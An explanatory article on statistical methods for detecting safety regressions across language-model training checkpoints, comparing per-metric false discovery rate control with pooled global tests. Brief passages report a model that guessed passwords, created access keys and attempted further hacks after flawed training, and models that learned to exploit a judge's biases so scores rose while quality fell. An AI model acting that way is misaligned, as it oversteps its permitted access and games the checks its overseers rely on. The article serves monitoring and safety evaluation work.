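# Per-metric false discovery rate control versus a single global test for detecting safety regressions across training checkpoints

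## What is monitored, and the two questions asked of it

Developers of large language models save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Running the same safety tests on every checkpoint shows how the model's behaviour changes, such as how often it complies with harmful requests or misreports its own work. Each score tracked across checkpoints is a metric, and all the metrics together form a battery. A safety regression is a lasting shift of a metric in the unsafe direction. Regressions are hard to spot by eye because every score contains random noise, and in a large battery some metric nearly always looks worse than it did at the last checkpoint. There are two main statistical remedies. One is to test each metric separately for a shift and then correct for the number of tests, usually by limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged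 metrics that are false alarms. The other is to pool the whole battery into a single test.

Testing only the finished model can miss behaviour that is visible midway through training, though it would be cheaper. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators with access to a developer's internal systems check whether models remain aligned throughout their lifecycle. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) also commit to "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute or stage of development.

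### A table of counts

To measure one metric at one checkpoint, a developer sends a fixed set of n prompts to the model, and a judge, usually another language model, labels the response to each prompt safe or unsafe. The measurement is the number of unsafe responses out of n. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses this method for several training stages of the open model OLMo 3, with one response per prompt and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Its supplementary tests use other judges, and it warns that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. The judge therefore has to stay the same throughout the run, because switching judges can look like a sudden change in many metrics at once.

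With m metrics and T checkpoints, the counts fill a table of m rows and T columns. De and Mukherjee (2020), in *Exact Tests for Offline Changepoint Detection in Multichannel Binary and Count Data*, study data of this form, with "channels" in place of metrics. They ask whether each row has a changepoint, a column after which the underlying rate changes.

One example will serve throughout. A developer scores 60 checkpoints on 100 metrics, with 200 prompts per metric, which makes 6,000 cells and 1.2 million responses. Every metric starts with an underlying unsafe rate of 5%. For 97 of them the rate never changes. For the other three it rises to 7% after checkpoint 40. Two rows of the table might look like this (the counts are invented):

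| Metric | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | … | Checkpoint 40 | Checkpoint 41 | … | Checkpoint 60 | Underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests | 11 | 8 | … | 10 | 14 | … | 9 | 5% throughout |
| Self-harm advice | 9 | 12 | … | 10 | 12 | … | 17 | 5%, then 7% |

The developer sees the counts but not the last column. At a rate of 5% the expected count is 10, but by chance alone the actual count falls between 4 and 16 at about 97% of checkpoints. At 7% the expected count is 14. An unchanged metric reaches 14 or more at about 13% of checkpoints, so at any single checkpoint about 13 of the 97 unchanged metrics look as bad as a typical regressed one. Regressed metrics are easier to identify when the developer adds up counts across checkpoints. Over the last 20 checkpoints a regressed metric should collect about 280 unsafe responses, against 200 for an unchanged metric,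 and chance typically moves that total by only about 14.

Real batteries can include dozens of metrics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model, in which a judge model scores each transcript on several dozen dimensions. The company notes that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret because they depend on the choice of scenarios, and that they are mainly useful for comparing models. This is a reason to monitor shifts in the scores as well as whether they exceed a fixed limit.

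### Did anything regress, and which metrics?

A developer can use the table to answer two questions. The first is whether any metric regressed, and a yes works as an alarm. The second is which metrics regressed, and the answer is a possibly empty list.

An alarm alone is enough to hold back a release or pause a run until somebody has investigated, but to repair the damage the developer needs to know which metrics got worse. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on the further training of DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a dashboard that logs its metrics every 500 training steps for people to inspect. A persistent decline in one metric, the health of the model's syntax, could lead the developer to pause part of the training, check the recent data or change the mixture. An alarm that didn't name the metric would give much less guidance.

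The alarm uses a global test, which tests the whole table at once against the global null, the hypothesis that no metric changed. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) point out in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that the analysis of variance, the classic test for any difference among many groups, does not identify which effects are nonzero. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* also deals with a pure alarm problem, which is whether a large set of averages are all zero or a small fraction of them are not.

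Local testing produces the list of changed metrics by running one changepoint test per metric and then correcting for the number of tests. It also provides an alarm without a further test, because the developer can reject the global null whenever the list is not empty. Global testing does not also produce a list, and De and Mukherjee note that their global test cannot determine which channels were responsible for a change. However, a pooled test can clearly detect the combined shift across many metrics even when each shift is too small to put its metric on the list.

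The global null is that nothing changed, for better or for worse, but training is supposed to change things. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in misuse robustness, adherence to its constitution and self-initiated risky behaviour, with a few minor regressions, including in susceptibility to harmful system prompts. That comparison was between two finished models, but the same mixture can arise between checkpoints. A global test that is sensitive to changes in either direction would then reject the global null because of the improvements alone. A developer who wants to detect regressions specifically has to build the direction into the test or check it afterwards.

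The number of metrics that shift also matters. A change is sparse if it affects few metrics and dense if it affects many, with the boundary on the order of the square root of m. *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (2026) uses this convention in its simulations. For a battery of 100 metrics, its formulas give one changed metric in the sparse case, 10 in the moderate case and 70 in the dense case. The boundary is approximate because the definition does not specify constants. *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection* (2019) also includes a factor that grows slowly with the length of the series, which for 60 checkpoints would move the boundary from 10 to about 12. Three regressed metrics out of 100 is sparse under either definition.

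### Hypotheses, p-values and errors

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that nothing of interest has happened. For a single metric, the null hypothesis is that its underlying rate was the same at all checkpoints. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. For example, a crude test checks whether the rate at one checkpoint is still 5%. A count of 14 then has a p-value of 0.13, because an unchanged metric produces 14 or more unsafe responses 13% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the metric is unchanged, which also depends on how common regressions are.

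A test at the 5% level flags a metric when its p-value is 0.05 or less, which in the crude test means a count of 16 or more. The power of a test is the probability that it flags a metric that really did change. For a metric that has moved to 7%, the crude test's power is only about 33%. Proper changepoint tests improve on this mostly by using the rest of the row.

If a developer runs 100 tests at the 5% level and no metric has changed, chance alone will flag five metrics on average. If the tests are also independent, the probability of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, so an alarm triggered by any single flag would go off in almost every healthy run and be useless. In the running example, the 97 unchanged metrics produce nearly five false flags on average, so even if the tests find all three real regressions, the developer should expect more than half of the flags to be false.

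The metrics' errors tend to be correlated rather than independent, because the metrics come from the same model and often from similar prompts. Correlation leaves the average number of false flags at five but lowers the chance of at least one, because false flags cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good language models on 400 shared questions and compared every pair. Six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference in about 26% of trials. The correlated tests did so in 19.2%, still almost four times the nominal rate. On real data from six models, five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant at the 5% level without correction, but only three remained significant after it.

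Corrections for multiple testing commonly control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of flagging at least one metric that did not change. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to keep it at or below 5%. It divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of 100 metrics needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less to be flagged. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) is more lenient. The FDR is the share of flagged metrics that did not change, averaged over many hypothetical repetitions of the run, with the share counted as zero when nothing is flagged. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR with a p-value threshold that loosens as more of the p-values are small.

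The FWER and FDR can differ widely. Suppose a procedure always flags the three regressed metrics and, in one run out of four, also flags one unchanged metric. The FWER is 25%, but the FDR is only about 6%, because a quarter of the flags are false in one run out of four and none are false in the others. A developer who will recheck every flagged metric anyway may be content with that.

When no metric has changed, the FDR equals the FWER, because every entry on the list is false and the false share is 100% whenever the list has any entry. De and Mukherjee conclude that a local procedure that controls the FDR at 5% is also a valid 5% test of the global null. Local and global tests can therefore have the same limit on false alarms in a run where nothing changed, so the comparison between them depends on how often each detects a real change.

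### What the errors cost

A false alarm takes up staff time and, if the developer halts the run, wastes computing time and causes delay. Stopping early can also mean losing much of the intended benefit of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which argues for automatic flags when a model's behaviour shifts during fine-tuning, reports that for models trained on medical data, stopping at the safe step would have kept an average of 38.6% of the progress in training loss. None of the 11 models that had a safe step could keep 90%. Losing that progress may be justified if it avoids a misaligned model, but not if the alarm was false.

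An unnoticed regression can end up in the released model or the next one. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found by manual review that some computer-use tasks rewarded destructive actions. A few of them showed the model a login screen without giving it the credentials, which encouraged it to guess passwords or, in extreme cases, create new access keys. In test environments without this training flaw, the model still tried to guess credentials every time, and in around 20% of attempts it went on to more serious hacks. A later audit found that around half of the computer-use environments encouraged or allowed hacking, and Anthropic removed these from future runs for the time being.

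Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed dangerous checkpoints. A score that ranks checkpoints well can still classify them badly if the threshold is wrong. In one comparison in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), a simple linear predictor ranked the checkpoints of Mistral and Qwen models by danger almost perfectly. But with its preset threshold, it flagged all 45 safe Mistral checkpoints and missed all eight dangerous Qwen ones.

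### After the run or during it

De and Mukherjee work offline, with the whole table available before the analysis begins. In the running example, the developer would have 40 columns from before the change and 20 from after it. Offline analysis suits a review before release or an investigation into the source of a fault.

Monitoring during the run is online, meaning that the columns arrive one at a time and the developer must decide at each checkpoint using only the data so far. At checkpoint 42, there are only two columns from after the change. The developer also checks the table repeatedly, and each look is another chance for a false alarm, so a test designed for a single look no longer holds its nominal error rate. However, detecting a regression early leaves time to change the rest of the run.

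Online monitors often use a limit on false alarms instead of a significance level. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can predict technical failures, such as a collapse in reward, rather than safety regressions. Its monitors check 100 failed and 200 healthy runs at up to four checkpoints each, using only data logged up to each checkpoint, and may raise at most one false alarm per five healthy runs. That rate might be tolerable for a team that trains a few large models a year, but a team that fine-tunes hundreds of small ones would regularly have to investigate false alarms.

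## Testing one metric for a shift across checkpoints

Local testing starts with a single row of the table and its T unsafe counts. If the developer knew when a change might have happened, they could compare the average count before that date with the average after it. Because the date is unknown, changepoint tests make that comparison at every possible split of the series and then adjust for having tried many splits.

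### Comparing before and after at every split

Let S_t be the number of unsafe responses over the first t checkpoints and S_T the total over all of them. For a split after checkpoint t, the average count is S_t/t before the split and (S_T − S_t)/(T − t) after it. The CUSUM statistic (short for cumulative sum) is the largest weighted gap between the two averages:

CUSUM(δ) = max over t of [(t/T)(1 − t/T)]^δ × |(S_T − S_t)/(T − t) − S_t/t|

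The exponent δ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the splits near the ends of the series count. Such a split compares an average over many checkpoints with a noisy average over very few, so chance alone often produces a large gap. With δ = 0, the statistic is not corrected for this. With δ = 1/2, every split has the same variance when nothing has changed. With δ = 1, the ends count for even less, and the formula simplifies to the largest distance between the running total and a straight line, |S_t − (t/T)S_T|, divided by T. De and Mukherjee cite the standard advice for long series, which is to use δ = 1/2 to locate a change, δ = 1 to limit false alarms and δ = 0 to limit misses. They found no such clear division in short series. A developer who only cares about regressions can drop the absolute value and look only for increases.

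The choice of weight can greatly affect the estimated date. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small language model for 30,800 steps and tracked its preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in 67 categories. They dated the shift in each category with an unweighted CUSUM, trimmed slightly at the ends, and with a second method from the library ruptures. In one category, the estimated shift was at step 30,000 with CUSUM and step 8,200 with ruptures. In another, the estimates were 350 and 9,750. Many of the CUSUM dates lie near the start or end of training, as expected of a statistic with δ = 0, although the steady trends in these series may also contribute.

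The likelihood ratio statistic measures how much better two rates fit the data than one. Write p for the unsafe rate over the whole series, p₁ for the rate up to the split and p₂ for the rate after it, and let H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). With n prompts per checkpoint, the statistic is

LR = max over t of 2n[T·H(p) − t·H(p₁) − (T − t)·H(p₂)]

The minimum-p statistic is the smallest of the ordinary two-sample p-values computed at each of the T − 1 splits. It still has to be corrected for the number of splits.

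### The exact conditional test

To turn any of these statistics into a p-value, the developer needs its distribution when nothing has changed. That distribution depends on the underlying rate, which is unknown. De and Mukherjee remove this dependence by conditioning on the total count, S_T. Their lemma shows that if the counts are independent and binomial with a constant rate, the distribution of the partial sums S_1, …, S_(T−1) given S_T does not depend on the rate. The number of prompts can differ between checkpoints, and the lemma also holds for Poisson counts.

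Suppose 12 of 1,200 responses were unsafe. If the unsafe rate never changed across checkpoints, every way of distributing the 12 unsafe labels among the 1,200 responses is equally likely, whether the rate was 1% or 5%, because the rate affects only how many unsafe labels there are. The developer can therefore shuffle the labels many times and recalculate the statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

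An invented example, like the earlier table, has six checkpoints with 200 prompts each and unsafe counts of 1, 0, 1, 1, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so a constant rate would add about two per checkpoint. The shortfall in the table is the running total expected at that rate minus the actual running total. The one-sided p-values come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many of the 12 unsafe labels fall in the first t checkpoints after a random shuffle.

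| Split after checkpoint | Average before | Average after | Shortfall | p-value at this split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 3 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 4 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4.50 | 5 | 0.0037 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 5.00 | 3 | 0.036 |

Every statistic is most extreme at the split after checkpoint 4, where the likelihood ratio is about 8.8. The smallest p-value is 0.0037, but 0.68% of all shuffles produce a smallest p-value at least that low, so the correct p-value for the whole search is 0.0068. A Bonferroni correction for five splits would have given 0.018, which is too strict here because neighbouring splits share most of their data. The one-sided CUSUM test with δ = 1 also gives 0.0068, because the shuffles with a shortfall of five or more are the same 0.68%.

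### When exactness matters

The older method relies on an approximation for long series. As T grows, the gap between the running total and the straight line behaves more like a Brownian bridge, a continuous random path that starts and ends at zero and whose maximum has a known distribution. For the six checkpoints above, this approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.015, more than twice the exact one. The approximate p-value is too large because a continuous path can also peak between checkpoints, so its maximum tends to be larger than chance would produce in a series of six points.

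De and Mukherjee compared the two kinds of test by simulation at the 10% level, estimating the exact thresholds from 50,000 random series. With 50 or 200 yes-or-no observations and a change in the middle, the Brownian-bridge tests had reasonable power. When the change came four-fifths of the way through, the exact likelihood ratio and minimum-p tests did significantly better. For Poisson counts the exact tests won throughout at T = 10, and the approximate ones became comparable at around T = 50. Rare events also favour the exact tests, because the normal approximation behind the Brownian bridge is poor when most counts are zero or one. (The same paper's simulations with many channels come later.)

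Safety monitoring often meets all three conditions. Severe behaviours are rare, some series are very short, and developers most want to catch the most recent change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* saved only eight checkpoints per fine-tuning run, one every five steps, and in its early-stopping analysis the last safe point typically fell between steps 8 and 24. In the running example, the gap at the true changepoint should be about 4.5 standard errors with the full 60 checkpoints, but only about 1.8 at checkpoint 42, when there are two columns of data after the change. An exact test makes the best use of those two columns, but it can't make up for having so little data after the change.

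### Fixed prompts and sampled responses

The lemma assumes independent binomial counts. Real counts violate this assumption in several ways, some of which make the test reject too rarely and others too often.

The binomial model would be right if the developer drew fresh prompts for every checkpoint. Developers normally reuse the same ones, and some prompts elicit unsafe answers far more often than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question. A score tracked on fixed questions along a training curve shows only the prediction noise. The binomial formula includes both. If prompt i has its own unsafe rate p_i, with average p, the variance of the count is

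Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = n·p(1 − p) − Σ(p_i − p)²

The binomial formula leaves out the last term. Suppose 20 of the 200 prompts produce an unsafe response half the time and the other 180 never do. The average rate is 5%, but the variance of the count is 5, while the binomial formula gives 9.5. A binomial test then raises fewer false alarms than its nominal level allows and misses real regressions that a test using the correct variance could catch. Lower sampling temperatures, which make responses more repeatable, should widen the gap between the two variances. On a code-reasoning benchmark, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2.

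Pairing by prompt removes the excess caution. The developer shuffles each prompt's responses among the checkpoints instead of shuffling all labels together. This applies De and Mukherjee's lemma to one prompt at a time, so the unknown p_i drop out as the common rate did before. Prompts that are always safe or always unsafe look the same after any shuffle and add no noise.

For just two checkpoints, the equivalent is McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts whose label changed. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that includes it among its paired tests. Suppose the unsafe count rises from 10 to 18 out of 200. An unpaired exact test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.09. If nine prompts turned unsafe and one turned safe, McNemar's test gives 0.011. If the developer samples several responses per prompt, a paired comparison should treat each prompt's responses as one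 cluster. The library includes a method that resamples whole clusters for this reason.

More responses per prompt also reduce prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison. A paired comparison lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question in a paired comparison lowers it to 2 to 4. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can help too. In one comparison of two training runs, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the paired test statistic from 1.7 to 3.5. All this evidence comes from tests of correctness, and refusal rates might behave differently.

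### Judges that make mistakes

A judge with constant error rates reduces the test's power but doesn't invalidate it. Suppose the judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate rises from 5% to 7%, the measured rate rises from about 6.9% to 8.4%, and the expected gap in the running example falls from 4.5 standard errors to about 3.0.

Errors that change during training are more dangerous because they can make the metric shift when the behaviour hasn't changed. If the model starts to write longer answers and the judge is harsher on long answers, the unsafe count rises. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many numerical measures of agreement the risk is highest when the judge and humans agree almost perfectly.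 It proposes prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's bias and corrects both the metric's estimate and its uncertainty.

For a changepoint, the human labels have to come from both sides of the split to test whether the bias itself moved. Arawjo's software accepts as few as 15 labels, but at a 5% unsafe rate, 15 labeled responses would include about one unsafe response, so confirming a shift of two percentage points would take far more labels.

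Training against a judge can also teach a model to exploit the judge's preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge, such as a preference for self-praise, and trained a small model on its scores. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the judge's score kept rising while the score without the bias stalled or fell. A safety metric whose judge shares such a bias could improve while safety gets worse.

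### Correlated checkpoints and gradual changes

Even with a perfect judge, the underlying rate may vary slightly between checkpoints, and nearby checkpoints tend to vary together because they are nearly the same model. The binomial model does not account for this. If the correlation between successive counts is 0.5 and fades geometrically, the variance of a long average is three times what independence implies. A result that appears to be three standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.001, is then only 1.7, with a p-value of about 0.04. Ignoring the correlation makes false alarms more frequent, and no general rule determines whether this outweighs the caution that comes from fixed prompts.

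One partial remedy is to shuffle whole checkpoints instead of individual responses. This allows for extra noise shared by all prompts at a checkpoint, but it still assumes that checkpoints are independent, and the test loses much of its power in a short series. In the six-checkpoint example, the two high counts fall in the last two places in one out of 15 arrangements, so the p-value rises from 0.0068 to 0.067. Most of the apparent strength of that result came from assuming the binomial model. A longer series or repeated healthy runs would let the developer estimate the extra noise directly.

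The tests also assume a sudden jump. Wang and colleagues dated the start of judge exploitation with 12 pairs of thresholds. For one bias, the dates ranged only from step 91 to step 95, but for another, which rewarded a difficult output format, they ranged from step 301 to step 443. A CUSUM can still detect a gradual rise of this kind, but it tends to place the changepoint somewhere in the middle of the rise, so a developer who inspects only the training data from around that point may miss the cause.

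### Drift in healthy runs

"No change" is often the wrong null hypothesis, because metrics also move in healthy runs. With enough data, the test will reject the null for every metric that moves. These rejections are statistically correct, but they are useless as an alarm because healthy runs would trigger it too.

Drift can also hide a regression. Suppose an unsafe rate falls steadily from 10% to 5% over the first 40 checkpoints and then jumps to 7% for the last 20. The average is 7.5% before the jump and 7% after it. At every other possible split, the average is also lower after the split than before it, so a test for an increase in the average misses the jump.

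*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an alarm as the first time a detection statistic crosses a threshold chosen under a reference regime, and notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift. For training runs, the developer has to specify the reference regime.

One option is to model the trend in the unsafe rate with a smooth curve and test for a jump away from it. If the log-odds of an unsafe response change linearly over time, the conditional method still works. The developer conditions on the sum of the counts weighted by checkpoint number as well as the plain total, which removes the unknown slope and starting rate from the test. The weakness is that the curve is hard to choose, because a stiff curve leaves ordinary drift unmodeled, which can trigger false alarms, and a flexible one can fit the safety regression as if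 it were part of the trend.

The other option is to compare the run with healthy reference runs. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, gives a complete recipe. At each point in training, take the signal's change over the past ten epochs (passes through a fixed amount of training data) and subtract the median change in the reference runs at the same point. Then divide by a robust measure of how much the reference runs vary, which gives a standardised deviation z_t. A running CUSUM adds up these deviations:

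C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The constant k, here 0.5, makes the sum shrink back towards zero unless the signal keeps deviating in the same direction. Kakati sets the alarm threshold by scoring each reference run against the others and adding 10% to the highest value any of them reaches.

A reference can fit one model well and another badly. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* calibrated its monitors the same way for four models, but its linear predictor wrongly flagged every safe Mistral checkpoint, 13.5% of the safe LLaMA ones, 2% of the Gemma ones and none of the Qwen ones. A more flexible predictor cut the false alarm rate on Mistral to 11%.

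### How change detectors have performed on training signals

Two trials from 2026 tested CUSUM-type alarms on runs with known damage and healthy runs. Neither tracked counts of unsafe responses, so their results are better evidence about the detectors and drift than about safety metrics.

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, trained the language model Qwen3-0.6B normally for 300 steps and then split the run into a healthy branch and three damaged ones, with three random seeds. The damage came from too high a learning rate, a few repeated training examples, or a switch to mathematics problems. The detector checked five statistics of the model's internal representations for both rises and falls, using the healthy branches of two seeds to set thresholds for the third.

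Kakati trained small image encoders on synthetic pictures, where the correct content of the representation was known, and scored alarms on 26 runs that lost some of that content and 13 that did not. An alarm counted as a hit only if it came within ten epochs of the start of the decline. The Kakati rows below show results selected after the fact from many combinations of signal and method.

| Trial | Signal and detector | Damaged runs caught | Healthy runs with a false alarm |
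|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Five representation statistics, running CUSUM | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Wang | The same, measured from the point where the branches split | 9 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Wang | Loss on held-out text, fixed threshold | 9 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| Kakati | A penalty term in the training objective, moving average | 9 of 26 | 2 of 13 |
| Kakati | Estimated dimension of the representation, best method | 9 of 26 | 6 or 7 of 13 |
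| Kakati | Spread of the representation, computed with knowledge of the true content, CUSUM or moving average | 23 to 25 of 26 | at most 1 of 13 |

The last row suggests that the choice of signal mattered more than the choice of detector. Methods that missed most declines caught nearly all of them once the signal contained the relevant information, although a real training run would not supply that information. In the Qwen trial, too, a plain threshold on held-out loss was at least as fast as the CUSUM in eight of nine damaged branches. These results are encouraging for safety metrics, which measure the behaviour of interest more directly than representation statistics do, but they don't show how often safety metrics would raise false alarms.

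Language models that read the training logs are another kind of detector. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, models with access to the full logs and configuration caught 22% to 36% of failing runs at a threshold that allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. The models cited the run's configuration in 77% of their false alarms, compared with 50% of their correct early alarms, where they cited the shape of the curve and the size of the gradients instead.

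The false alarms in the Qwen trial came mainly from having too few reference runs. Healthy seeds differed from one another by more than the noise within each seed, and two of them were not enough to predict how a third might behave. Measuring each branch from its own starting point removed one false alarm, but the other two healthy branches still triggered alarms 140 and 240 steps after the split. Healthy is also hard to define, because whether a change is a regression can depend on what the developer wanted. In one "damaged" branch, the switch to mathematics lowered the loss on new mathematics problems from 1.40 to 1.10, as intended, but the loss on general instructions rose from 2.58 to 2.98.

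The number of reference runs a band needs depends on the false alarm rate a team will accept. If K reference runs and the monitored run are all healthy and come from the same process, the monitored run has a one in K + 1 chance of straying further than every reference run. That chance is 33% per signal with two reference runs and 20% with four. Reaching 5% takes 19 runs, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005 for a battery of 100 metrics would take 1,999. A team that fine-tunes small models might be able to do 19 runs. The developer of a large model will usually have to assume a particular shape for the noise to get p-values small enough to remain significant after correction for the whole battery.

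## From many p-values to a list of regressed metrics

Testing every row of the table gives the developer m p-values, one per metric. The developer then has to decide how small a p-value must be for its metric to be listed as a regression. If α is the accepted error level, the Bonferroni threshold is α/m for every metric, while the threshold in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) depends on how many of the other p-values are small.

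### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, compare the i-th smallest of the m p-values, p(i), with i·α/m. If k is the largest i for which p(i) ≤ i·α/m, BH flags the k metrics with the smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its threshold, BH flags no metrics.

Suppose a battery has 20 metrics and α is 0.10. The five smallest p-values are in the table, and all the others are above 0.11.

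| Rank i | p-value | BH bar, i × 0.005 | Meets BH bar | Meets Bonferroni bar, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | no | no |

BH flags four metrics and Bonferroni flags two. BH cannot flag the other 15 metrics because their p-values are above 0.10, the highest BH threshold. BH flags every metric up to the last one in the ranking whose p-value meets its threshold. If the third p-value were 0.017, it would miss its threshold of 0.015, but BH would still flag that metric because the fourth p-value meets its threshold.

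The p-value cutoff rises with each flagged metric because BH limits the share of false flags, not their number. If the developer flags every metric with a p-value of at most t, chance produces at most m·t false flags on average. Dividing that by the number of flagged metrics gives a rough upper estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure picks the t that makes the list as long as possible while keeping this estimate at or below α. At t = 0.018, the estimate is 0.36 false flags out of four, or 9%. At t = 0.031, it is 0.62 out of five, or 12.4%, which is above α.

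Whether a metric is on the list therefore depends on the rest of the battery. If there were no other small p-values, the metric at 0.018 would have a threshold of 0.005 and stay off the list. If the developer instead added ten metrics that were certain to regress, the metric at 0.031 would have rank 15 out of 30 and a threshold of 0.05, so BH would flag it despite no new evidence about it. This is a good reason to finalize the battery before the run starts.

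In the running example, with 100 metrics and α = 0.05, the first three BH thresholds are 0.0005, 0.0010 and 0.0015. Only three metrics have regressed, so BH can hardly be more lenient than Bonferroni. If the date of the change were known, a regressed metric's p-value would fall below 0.0005 about 89% of the time after all 60 checkpoints, and below 0.0015 about 94% of the time. At checkpoint 42, the figures would be only 7% and 12%. Having to search for the date lowers all four figures. If 30 metrics had regressed by the same amount, the BH threshold would settle near 0.015 by the end of the run. BH would then catch about 99% of them, while Bonferroni would still catch 89%.

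### Why the procedure controls the false discovery rate

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof for independent p-values. Wang replaces the p-value of one unchanged metric with zero and lets r be the number of metrics BH would then flag. BH flags that metric in the real data exactly when its actual p-value is at most r·α/m, in which case the real list also has r entries and the metric makes up 1/r of it.

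The number r depends only on the other metrics, so it is independent of this metric's p-value. Given r, the chance of a p-value that small is r·α/m. The metric's expected contribution to the false share is therefore

(1/r) × (r·α/m) = α/m,

whatever r is. Adding up the contributions of all m₀ unchanged metrics gives an FDR of α·m₀/m. In the running example that is 0.05 × 97/100, or 4.85%.

Tests on counts can produce only certain p-values, so the chance of a small one may be lower than the formula assumes. The FDR is then at most α·m₀/m. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) confirms this bound for discrete tests. If the developer tests only for increases in the unsafe rate, a metric that improved counts as one of the m₀, and listing it is an error.

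Adaptive versions of BH try to close the gap between α·m₀/m and α by estimating the share of unchanged metrics, m₀/m, from the data and running BH at α divided by that estimate. If 70 of the 100 metrics had changed, this could raise the level from 0.05 to about 0.167. With three changed metrics, even knowing m₀ exactly would raise it only to 0.0515, and the threshold for the smallest p-value would rise from 0.0005 to 0.000515.

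The estimate of the share of unchanged metrics is also subject to error. A simple estimator doubles the share of p-values above 0.5, since about half of the unchanged metrics should fall there. With 97 independent unchanged metrics, chance typically moves this estimate by about ten percentage points, over three times the gap it is meant to recover. When few metrics change, adaptive BH can improve on standard BH by almost nothing.

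### The list as an alarm

The list also works as an alarm. De and Mukherjee use a local test that rejects the global null whenever BH flags anything. When no metric has changed, the FDR equals the FWER, so this test has at most an α chance of a false alarm.

BH flags at least one metric exactly when p(i) ≤ i·α/m for some i. The Simes test, which combines many p-values into one test of the global null, rejects under the same condition. Its p-value is the smallest value of m·p(i)/i. In the 20-metric example, the values for the first five ranks are 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.124, and the Simes p-value is 0.02. So when local testing and a pooled test are both used as alarms, comparing them amounts to comparing the Simes test with the pooled test.

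The Simes test is at least as powerful as a Bonferroni alarm, which uses only the smallest p-value. With 20 metrics and α = 0.10, p-values of 0.006 and 0.009 miss Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005 but trigger Simes, because the second-smallest is below 0.010. The advantage is usually small. With 100 independent unchanged metrics and a 5% level, Bonferroni already raises a false alarm in 4.88% of runs, so Simes can raise one in at most another 0.12% of runs. When there are many metrics and few of them change, *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* finds that an FDR-based alarm has the same detection limit as an alarm based on the most extreme metric alone.

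FDR and FWER are equal only when no metric has changed. Once some metrics have regressed, the chance that BH also flags an unchanged one can be well above α, because BH controls only the average share of false flags in its list. A developer who wants a list of regressed metrics with FWER control can get one by applying closed testing, described later, to global tests.

### What the guarantee leaves open

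The FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the run, and the false share of any particular list can be far from it. For example, the false share of a list with four entries can be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so it cannot be exactly 10%. Benjamini and Hochberg explain that no procedure can control the realised share in every run, because if no metric has changed, a single flag makes it 100%. For the same reason, no procedure can control the average share among non-empty lists.

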